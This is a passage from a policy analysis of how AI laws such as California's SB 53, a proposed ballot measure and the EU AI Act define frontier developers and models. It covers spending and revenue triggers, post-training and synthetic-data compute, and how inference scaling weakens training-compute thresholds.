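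Triggers based on a company's spending or revenue suit risks that arise before a model reaches the public. Thieves can steal a half-trained model, and a company can use an unreleased one to speed up its own research. SB 53 already has a duty that addresses such risks and would make little sense if it applied to a single released product. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

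A spending trigger also avoids most of the counting problems in training compute thresholds. The company doesn't need to decide when training began, which model an experiment belonged to or whether a teacher model counts towards its student. Continual training stays in the total because each update costs money. The cost of abandoned runs counts too, even though the European Commission leaves their computing out of a model's compute. A company could learn how to build a better model from ten failed runs of 9 × 10^25 operations each without any of them passing 10^26, but at $2 an hour those runs would add about $1.3 billion to its research expense.

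Research spending also includes some of the inference that training compute thresholds ignore. If a company runs thousands of agents to write its code and design its experiments, the compute they use is a research cost. Inference for customers is a cost of revenue instead, so a company that sells access to a powerful model but does little new research could fall below a research spending threshold. A lawmaker could add cost of revenue to the test, but the developer of a popular chatbot with modest abilities might then count as a frontier developer.

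Renting still affects this test, though less than it affects one based on capital spending. A rented run enters research expense at its full price, while a run on owned chips enters through depreciation. In the worked example, the rented run adds $140 million and the run on owned chips adds $40 million to $60 million. A regulator could reduce this gap by giving every company's GPU-hours a standard price, but that would bring back the market-price problem that SB 1047 had.

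### Diversified companies

Ordinary accounts show research and development as one figure. A drug company may spend $10 billion on research, $600 million of it on AI, and a car maker may count self-driving software as AI although it trains no general-purpose model. A trigger based on total research spending would cover both companies, while one based on AI research spending would depend on a category that ordinary accounts don't include and that each company would have reasons to define narrowly.

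American tax law offers a partial answer, because companies that claim the federal research tax credit have to identify which products or processes their research expenses belong to. Payments for renting computers for qualifying research can count towards the credit, so tax advisers already separate much of the spending that a regulator would want. But the credit excludes depreciation on a company's own chips and research done outside the United States. A new law would need its own definition of the spending to be counted and an auditor's report on that one figure, which seems affordable for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars.

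Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed California ballot measure submitted in January, combines several tests instead of relying on one. A company must do substantial frontier AI research in California, either by having its main research site there or by employing at least 100 people in such work in the state. It must also control a system above a capability threshold that a new state commission would define, and meet at least two of these six measures of size:

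- a market value above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products or services;
- training a system with more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees worldwide in AI work.

The drug company would meet the spending test and probably one or two others, so it would be large enough. But it would not be covered if it had no system above the capability threshold. The measure leaves the hardest decision to the commission. For up to 150 days after the commission starts work, a system would qualify if it used more than 10^26 training operations, passed professional examinations in at least three fields, or worked alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours.

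The two-of-six rule makes it harder to escape coverage by changing one number. A developer that rents every chip can still qualify through its value and the capital it has raised, and one that trains continually, without any identifiable single run, can qualify through its spending and staff. Open models are a large gap, however, because the measure covers only systems over which the company has "exclusive operational control". Publishing the parameters under an unrestricted licence ends coverage, although the company would have to assess the risks first.

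The measure also covers inference. Until the commission wrote its own criteria, a company would have to give notice when it trained or deployed a system using more than 10^26 operations, or 50% more than its previous best system if that figure was lower. But the text doesn't say over what period to count deployment. Anthropic's cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 would have paid for 70 million GPU-hours, at $2 each, about every 11 days. If the count is cumulative, any widely used model would eventually exceed the threshold, however weak it was.

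### SB 53's revenue test

California lawmakers added a revenue test to SB 53 to protect small companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, proposed defining "large developers" as those that met the compute threshold and had more than $100 million in annual revenue. By September the figure was $500 million. The committee described the increase as one of several changes made to answer opposition to the bill, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

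Like Heim and Koessler, *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, argues that high training costs already exempt small developers from a compute threshold. The revenue test exempts them from the heavier duties even if computing gets cheaper.

The revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model. This answers most of the objection about diversified firms, but it also means the revenue test can't cover developers that the compute threshold misses. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train has no duties, even if the model is more capable than one above the threshold.

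Revenue doesn't depend on whether a developer rents its chips or how often it updates a model. It increases with the inference that customers pay for, so it roughly indicates how widely people use the company's products. It doesn't measure inference the company uses internally, so a long internal run of research agents would leave it unchanged.

Accounting rules affect revenue too. A developer that sells a model through a cloud company's marketplace might report the whole price as revenue, or only the share it receives, depending on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. Accountants call that company the principal and the other the agent. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* expected this question to be a focus of the securities regulator's review. If customers pay $600 million for a model and the cloud company keeps a quarter,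 the developer reports $600 million if it is the principal. If the cloud company is the principal and resells the model, the developer reports $450 million and falls below California's revenue threshold. SB 53 refers to "annual gross revenues" without saying which figure to use for sales through partners.

### Affiliates and companies without revenue

A large company could try to stay below a revenue threshold by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. SB 53 prevents this by counting the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its owner. A minority investor is usually not an affiliate. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in Anthropic, but the sales of each would count towards Anthropic's total only if that company controlled it. Control is unlikely because Anthropic's prospectus gives its founders' company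 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board.

The line makes sense for ordinary investments, since a start-up shouldn't count as a large developer just because a pension fund owns 2% of it. But a developer can get most of its money and chips from one giant company while staying legally independent. A lawmaker could count an investor's revenue when the investor supplies, say, more than half of the developer's computing, and the developer's accounts would help identify such cases.

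Well-funded companies without revenue are harder to deal with. An AI company may spend years on research before selling anything, and Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a summary of the filing written by ChatGPT-6, gives its revenue as $41 million that year and $386 million in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have counted as a smaller developer through December, because the law looks at the previous calendar year. Yet it earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Tully.

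Theft or dangerous internal use can cause harm even when a company has no sales, and a company with billions of dollars from investors can pay for compliance. This weakens the argument for a revenue test that companies without sales have fewer users to harm and less money for compliance. A research-spending test would have come much closer to covering Anthropic in 2023, since its computing bill alone was near the ballot measure's $500 million line. The measure's tests of market value and capital raised would also cover a rich company that has spent little so far.

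A lawmaker could base the heavier duties on whichever is larger, revenue or AI research spending, and count the highest figure from the past three years. A company that trained a powerful model, cut its research budget and kept selling access would remain covered for a while. The revenue lag would still need a separate fix, such as making duties begin one quarter after the company crosses the threshold.

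Any rule for companies must also define which companies it covers. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would be legally binding on all frontier AI developers. A government agency would supervise it, and members could appeal to that agency and then to a federal court. The organisation could update its technical rules faster than a legislature could amend a statute, but its founding law would still have to define a frontier developer by compute, money or what its models can do.

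## Training that continues after the first run

Developers usually keep working on a model after pretraining ends. They fine-tune it, train it with reinforcement learning, and often keep improving it while customers are using it. Regulators have to decide how much of this later work counts toward the compute total they compare with a threshold, and which company that total belongs to when a second company continues the training.

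### How models change after pretraining

Since OpenAI announced its o1 model in late 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, which is called reasoning training. Models also produce much of the training material. For Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot had models generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

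In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. In the figures below for later models, the other stages take a larger share. The Grok 4 figure comes from Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), and the others come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Later work | Compute compared with pretraining |
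|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-high | Reasoning training | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| Microsoft's phi-4 | Writing synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o | About 25% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Reinforcement learning | Roughly 100% |

Four models are too few to show a trend. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case, and its figure for o1 is a best guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

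Epoch AI also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pretraining compute catches up in four to seven months. Its growth then has to slow, because once reasoning training uses most of the training compute, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

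Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, keeps updating a model it didn't pretrain. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model based on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor first continued the pretraining on data that emphasised code and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, from the same saved copy of Kimi K2.5, using harder tasks and new training methods. It has also begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If Cursor sells that model as the next Composer, customers will see another version of the same product, even though its base model is new.

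### Why reasoning training makes the total a weaker guide

Epoch AI objects to a simple total of training compute mainly because some operations improve a model far more than others. Between GPT-4o and o1-high, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI used little extra training compute for this, although o1-high also computes for longer when it answers. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of further pretraining would have made almost no difference. R1-Zero scored 10% on a mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps.

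If a threshold counts operations from later training the same as those from pretraining, the total will understate what the model can do. Epoch AI warns that a future model could stay far below a threshold and still be much more capable than the models the threshold was meant to cover. Periodic updates to the threshold would account for better pretraining algorithms, but Epoch AI doubts they would be enough when the training process itself is changing.

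Grok 4 complicates this argument. Ord reports that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP on post-training, enough by itself to reach the American threshold, and that performance does not seem to have improved significantly. He suggests that reinforcement learning may be extremely inefficient for frontier models. The two cases are compatible if early reasoning training brings large gains and later training brings much less. A compute total would then understate the capability of models with a little reasoning training and overstate it for models with a lot.

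A regulator couldn't easily correct for this by giving reinforcement learning more weight in the count. The right weight would depend on how much reinforcement learning the developer had already done and how good the pretrained model was, and Epoch AI says researchers still understand these interactions poorly.

Epoch AI also objects that some compute is never counted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. OpenAI researchers partly credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a strong "universal verifier", a model that judges other models' answers. The European Commission's count leaves out the compute used to train teacher and verifier models.

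Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds, partly because, as Heim and Koessler argued, developers allocate most of the compute before training begins. But a developer that decides each month how much more to train has no total to report in advance.

### Later training by the same developer

The European Commission dates a model's life from the start of its large pretraining run. It treats any later work by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, both before and after release. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), interprets this to mean that the original provider's later work never creates a new model, so the provider can't restart the compute count by renaming an update. A provider below 10^25 FLOP has to keep monitoring the model's compute for as long as the model exists.

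The AI Act's recital refers only to work "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that training after release doesn't count toward the threshold. But the Commission's instruction to keep monitoring makes sense only if that training counts.

Treating every update as the same model also affects compliance deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission applies this deadline to them "throughout their entire lifecycle". On that wording, a company that released a model in July 2025 and has updated it every month since would have until August 2027 to comply, even for a version it trained in late 2026. A competitor that released a newly pretrained model in late 2026 would have to comply immediately.

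*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission never clearly defines a model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all. For example, the Commission says distillation makes models hard to tell apart, but doesn't say whether a student model that a company distils from its own teacher model counts as a new model. If the student is the same model, it shares the teacher's classification as a systemic risk. If it is new, the provider starts a new compute count that leaves out the teacher's training.

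California's SB 53 also counts compute from later training toward the original run's total. A company must report serious incidents once it counts as a frontier developer, but a transparency report is due only when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

### A model that passes the threshold in month 14

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, releases it, and then uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP a month to improve it. Each month's work takes about 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly 2,900 chips running constantly. At $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $4.2 million. Cumulative training compute reaches 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in month 13 and 1.02 × 10^26 in month 14.

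The developer's EU duties do not change in month 14, because it passed 10^25 FLOP before release and must already assess and reduce systemic risks continuously. A developer at a tenth of the scale, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP plus 3 × 10^23 a month, would cross the EU's threshold in month 14 and have to submit a notification even if it released no new version.

In California, a routine monthly update in month 14 turns the developer's model into a frontier model. The developer must then report serious incidents, but it is less clear whether it must also publish a transparency report. The state could argue that the update counts as a new model because it is the first frontier model the company has deployed. The company could reply that it is an old product with 3% more training. After month 14, an update requires a report only if it is substantial. Large developers set their own criteria for this,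 and a long series of 3% updates might never meet them.

Coverage also depends on the company's plans. SB 53 covers a developer that "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a company that decided at the start on two years of updates would have been a frontier developer from the first day. A company that trained the same model but planned only three months ahead wouldn't be covered until about month 12.

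Measurement errors matter more when the total rises this slowly. A developer whose estimates are 10% too low would think it crossed the threshold in month 18 instead of month 14. Someone checking cloud records would have to add up more than a year of bills to find the mistake, because an order for 2,900 chips is too ordinary to look like a frontier training run.

### When another company continues the training

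The European Commission uses a different test when another company modifies a model without acting for the original provider. That company becomes the provider of a new model if the change is significant, and the Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign that it is. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

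A modifier that passes the test usually has to document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the original provider couldn't have foreseen how the risk would change.

If another company made the monthly updates in the example, each would use 5% of the original 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the updates counted together, the company would cross the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in month 7, when its total reached 2.1 × 10^25.

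The Commission's guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute used in successive updates, and refer to the compute used for "the modification", in the singular. If each update counts separately, the company making the updates never becomes a provider, even though after two years it would have used 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the original developer did.

Adding up the updates seems the better reading. The fraction is only an indicator of whether the model's generality, capabilities or risk has changed significantly, and seven small updates can change these as much as one large one. The Commission also treats the original provider's updates as continuous development of one model, so it would be odd to judge another company's updates separately. But the wording would support a company that did so, and adding up the updates would require modifiers to keep records that the Commission has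 never asked for.

| Who makes the monthly updates | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Covered from the start | Has a frontier model in month 14 |
| Another company | Becomes a provider in month 7 if updates add up, never if they don't | Becomes a frontier developer in month 34 |

California's result follows from the same definition of a frontier developer, which depends on the compute a developer has used or intends to use. On the plainest reading, a company that updates another company's model counts only its own compute, so at 3 × 10^24 operations a month it passes 10^26 in month 34. From month 14 until then, the model would have received more than 10^26 operations in total, but neither company would have used that many itself. During that period it would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, unless one of the companies planned to pass 10^26 alone.

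The EU test also depends on what the modifier knows. If it can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. In the monthly example, a single update of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then be just under the limit instead of a small fraction of it. The effect is much larger for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A modifier that knows this figure can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but one that can't find out or estimate it can use only about a ninetieth as much.

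For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that "directly" contributes to updating parameters. That may exclude the compute a model uses to write attempts during reinforcement learning. If so, in the earlier example of a model that writes ten attempts for each one it learns from, only 6 of every 26 operations would count. A modifier could then use about 1.4 times the original model's training compute before the counted compute reached the one-third limit.

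While the Commission was drafting the guidelines, the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) reported that the EU's AI Office assumed no existing modification would pass the test for systemic risk. Cursor's Composer 2 suggests this may not last. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot described Cursor's contribution as continued pretraining and "high-compute" reinforcement learning. Whether Cursor passed the test depends on how its compute compares with Moonshot's.

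Composer 2.5 also shows why a sensible rule would add up only the updates that the current parameters contain. If Cursor continued training from Composer 2, the compute for both belongs in the total. If Cursor restarted from the original Kimi K2.5, Composer 2.5 contains none of Composer 2's training, and adding the two would overstate its compute.

The Commission also has to decide case by case who modified the model, and it considers control over the parameters an important factor. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service may never hold the parameters, so the developer might have to count that fine-tuning towards its own total. A third company can hold the parameters when the customer works through a host, as Cursor did with Fireworks AI, which hosts models for inference and reinforcement learning.

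A better rule for adding up the compute used in updates would still miss some of the most dangerous changes. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a compute test for modifications is fairly easy to measure, but that a company can stay just below the threshold. The test also misses changes that use little compute, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, and even a hundred of these would add up to very little.

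### Inference that makes training data

Much of the compute in later training is now inference, because models write the data that they or their successors learn from. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argues that a model can produce better training data when developers let it reason for a long time. This works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check each proof or program and keep only the good ones. Developers can add these to the pretraining data for the next model. Ord thinks this would mainly allow pretraining to keep growing, the kind of growth the thresholds were designed for.

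He is more concerned about a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer lets a model reason at length, which improves its answers but uses more compute. The developer then trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The new model can reason at length to reach still better answers, and the developer repeats the process.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. The program played 25,000 games against itself in each round, using its neural network to guide a search through thousands of possible moves. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. Within 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to nil. It peaked after 40 days and 29 million games, with an Elo rating (a standard measure of playing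 strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Even without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, explains that progress stopped when the network could no longer get much better at predicting the results of its own search.

Nobody knows whether the loop works as well for language models. A game of Go always has a clear winner, but for many questions there is no similar way to check the answer. Ord adds that progress might stop early, each round might need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. Reports suggested that OpenAI had trained its o3 model partly on the output of o1, but as of October 2025 Ord had not seen any company use the full loop successfully.

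The Commission counts much of the inference in such a loop toward the EU's training compute threshold, because its total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the threshold as "silent" on inference, which is accurate for duties on running a model but not for how compute is counted.

How much of the loop's compute counts toward one model's total depends on how the developer builds each successor. Suppose a developer starts with a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^24 in each round to generate reasoning and train on it. If it keeps training the same parameters, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did, the total passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the second round. If it trains a new model from scratch each time, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP including the compute to generate the data, every model stays below the threshold.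 Five generations would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP without triggering notification, since the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

*Beyond Training* lists other methods, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for getting a frontier model without crossing a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one. The Commission's rule is stricter here because it counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters a model starts from. A developer can avoid this by transferring an existing model's abilities through training data instead of parameters.

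The American state laws could treat the same text differently depending on when a developer trains on it. Their totals include computing for reinforcement learning, which should cover generating the attempts a model writes while it learns. The laws don't mention synthetic data, so a developer that stored those attempts and fine-tuned a model on them later could argue that the computing used to generate them didn't count. The EU's rule is also awkward when a developer trains on answers its model has already given to customers. Its wording would count the computing used to produce those answers toward the training total, although the developer used it to provide a service.

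Generating synthetic training data is also getting much cheaper. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, on the cheapest model that reached a given score. He did this work for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The cost fell by a median factor of about 73 per year. At that rate, synthetic data of a fixed quality that cost $73 million would cost about $1 million a year later.

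The estimate is very uncertain. Weighting the results by their precision gave a fall in price of about 32,000-fold a year, because one early and expensive model, o1, distorted the trend at one score level. Without that level, the fall was 27-fold. The falling prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between companies, as well as fewer operations. Thresholds are set in operations, so a 73-fold fall in price doesn't mean that the data adds 73 times less to a model's training total.

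Ruiloba Portilla's other finding is more relevant to the count. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the estimated size that makes the best use of their training compute, while developers train them on more data. A smaller model can have the same training compute but need fewer operations to write each token. For example, a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters and 3.3 × 10^13 training tokens takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and so does one with half the parameters and twice the tokens. Writing 10^13 tokens of training data would take 10^25 FLOP with the larger model and 5 × 10^24 with the smaller one.

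He concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place, but his data can't show whether any company is running it. Small models also make it cheaper to serve customers, so they don't prove that a company is using them to train successors. He cites one estimate that models stop benefiting from shrinking below about 30% of the compute-optimal size, though another group shrank them much further without harm.

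Ord's main worry for regulators is that a company could run such a loop privately. The compute would count towards the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but he writes that the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap somewhat. Companies have to notify the Commission before training ends if they can foresee crossing the threshold. The Commission also treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market when that use is essential to a product or service for others. That could cover an unreleased model that writes the training data for a released one. But the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, and a company could describe most rounds of the loop that way.

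For this reason Ord thinks it would be very valuable to require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. Such disclosures would be hard to check. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised an open letter to EU leaders that said the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify compute use itself. To check the kind of loop Ord describes, officials would need records of which inference jobs produced training data, and only the developer has those.

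## Capability gained by spending compute at inference

The same model can often solve much harder problems running for two days than for two seconds, but no training compute threshold counts the operations a finished model performs when someone uses it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that lawyers would have to stretch the AI Act's wording quite far to include them.

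### How a fixed model uses more compute

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, which gives it room to split a problem into steps or catch a mistake. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters, mainly on 60 problems from an American mathematics competition. One of them, a version of DeepSeek's R1, solved 37.8% of problems with 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The second doubling added twice as many tokens as the first but improved the score slightly less.

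A model can also attempt the same problem many times. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this parallel scaling, and a single longer line of reasoning sequential scaling. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of solving a problem, at least one succeeds 64% of the time in 20 attempts and more than 99% of the time in 100. This helps only if someone can pick out the right answer. A programmer can test each program and a hacker can see whether an attack worked, but a patient can't easily tell which of ten pieces of medical advice is best.

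McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured both kinds of scaling for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, models solved 42% of the questions on average when given five million tokens for one long attempt. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten shorter attempts, at least one attempt was right on 61% of the questions. Letting a model answer repeatedly raised its success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points without it.

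An agent works in a loop, sometimes for days. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result and chooses the next action. When the record of its work grows too long for the model to read at once, software replaces the older part with a summary.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster on a GPU. They rated each agent's best solution so far in Elo points and compared its progress with that from making independent attempts from scratch. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins ten times out of 11. Those ten-to-one odds equal 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in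 tokens.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, when they could build on their earlier work, several gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase, so an agent would have done better by starting again. On one packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short sessions by 355. The best human contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents don't yet learn from working on a problem for a long time as people do. If developers fix this, the same amount of inference will produce better results.

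### Running a small model as if it were a large one

If inference can make up for training, a model below a threshold can perform like one far above it. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. With 10,000 times more inference, he writes, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times the American threshold. His earlier essay for Forethought offered a rule of thumb for such estimates:

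effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

Under the rule, a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The model trained with 10^24 FLOP would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the figure in Ord's example.

Hardly anyone could run a model this way for every task, since the same chips would complete only one ten-thousandth as many tasks. But some people need only a few very good answers. Ord points out that heavy inference makes stolen parameters less valuable to a business, which would still have to pay for the computing. For someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon, heavy inference means more models might be good enough.

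Ord acknowledges that current methods often reach a plateau, after which more inference compute doesn't help, and that raising the plateau takes a lot of research. Developers have already raised it a long way. OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. In February 2025 Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break training thresholds. By October he wrote that it complicated the thresholds but wasn't necessarily a reason to abandon them. The most capable models would probably still need a lot of training compute, and they could use more inference too.

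### How much inference replaces how much training

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a 2023 Epoch AI report, Villalobos and Atkinson studied five techniques for trading one kind of compute for the other, including repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. As a rule of thumb, a developer could save one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Repeated attempts with selection required about 1.5 orders more inference compute for each order of training compute saved. Combining techniques could save two to three orders of training compute, beyond which adding inference compute no longer made up for using less in training.

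They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm. For these tasks, a developer could usefully spend up to six more orders of magnitude of compute on inference and save three on training. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this but named hacking as one. Ord's example saves three orders of magnitude of training compute by using four more on inference, which is at the optimistic end of their estimates even for tasks with easily checked answers.

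Villalobos and Atkinson wrote before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same tradeoff between training and inference compute in newer data, using public results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and reasoning over long documents. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He repeated this for groups of models with similar training compute, from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP.

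Scores levelled off as token use rose for models from every half-year examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed 111,300 tokens, while a group trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla puts that gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his own figures of 1.6 million and 111,300 tokens differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders. A gap of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, and the group with less training would have needed 2.8 million tokens. Both gaps are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the smaller one makes inference a better substitute for training and so weakens the thresholds more.

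| Estimate | Extra inference needed to match ten times more training compute | Training compute that 100 times more inference can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 10 times | 100 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his GPQA figures | 14 times | 53 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 27 times |
| Forethought, rule of thumb | 27 times | 25 times |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end | 100 times | 10 times |

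The last column assumes that the model hasn't reached its plateau. Epoch AI estimates that trading training compute for inference compute works over a range of a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

Ruiloba Portilla measured tokens rather than operations, which probably overstates how much extra compute the smaller models used. Under the usual scaling rule, a developer with ten times as much training compute makes the model about 3.2 times as large and trains it on about 3.2 times as much data. Each token from the smaller model then takes less than a third as many operations. On that assumption, using 14 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times as much compute.

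Other weaknesses in the data are harder to correct. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate. Models with more training compute also tend to be newer, so better algorithms may explain part of their advantage. He looked only at single runs, not at repeated attempts with selection, the method Villalobos and Atkinson thought could replace the most training on hacking tasks. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peaked also grew over time.

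OpenAI released two open models on the same day that allow a cleaner comparison. It trained gpt-oss-120b with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times as much as gpt-oss-20b, and both can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla thinks larger models get more from inference on harder and longer tasks.

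The 5.15 is a ratio of two slopes, each calculated from only two scores, one at low effort and one at high effort. If the smaller model barely improved on SciCode, the ratio could be large even if the larger model gained only a few points. Both models are also below the EU's threshold, so comparing them can't show what happens around 10^26.

Whether these results support a threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That works if models with more training compute do better at every token budget, because developers of the largest models can use more inference too. But a law may instead target models that reach a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon. Suppose a model needed 10^26 FLOP of training to give that help with ordinary inference. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then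 give the same help by using 14 to 25 times as many tokens, and it would be no safer because a better model existed.

### Hacking tasks at larger token budgets

Hacking is a good test of what extra inference compute adds because an attack either works or fails. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, models had up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run cost around $10, and the most expensive less than $60. Until late 2025, extra budget had rarely made much difference.

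Models' time horizons show the same effect. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes with 80% probability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents also needed more tokens for tasks that take people longer, using thousands for a minute of human work and millions for an hour.

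No law requires anyone to run such tests on models below a threshold. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice makes developers of the most advanced models take inference into account, but these rules apply only to models that already count as posing systemic risk.

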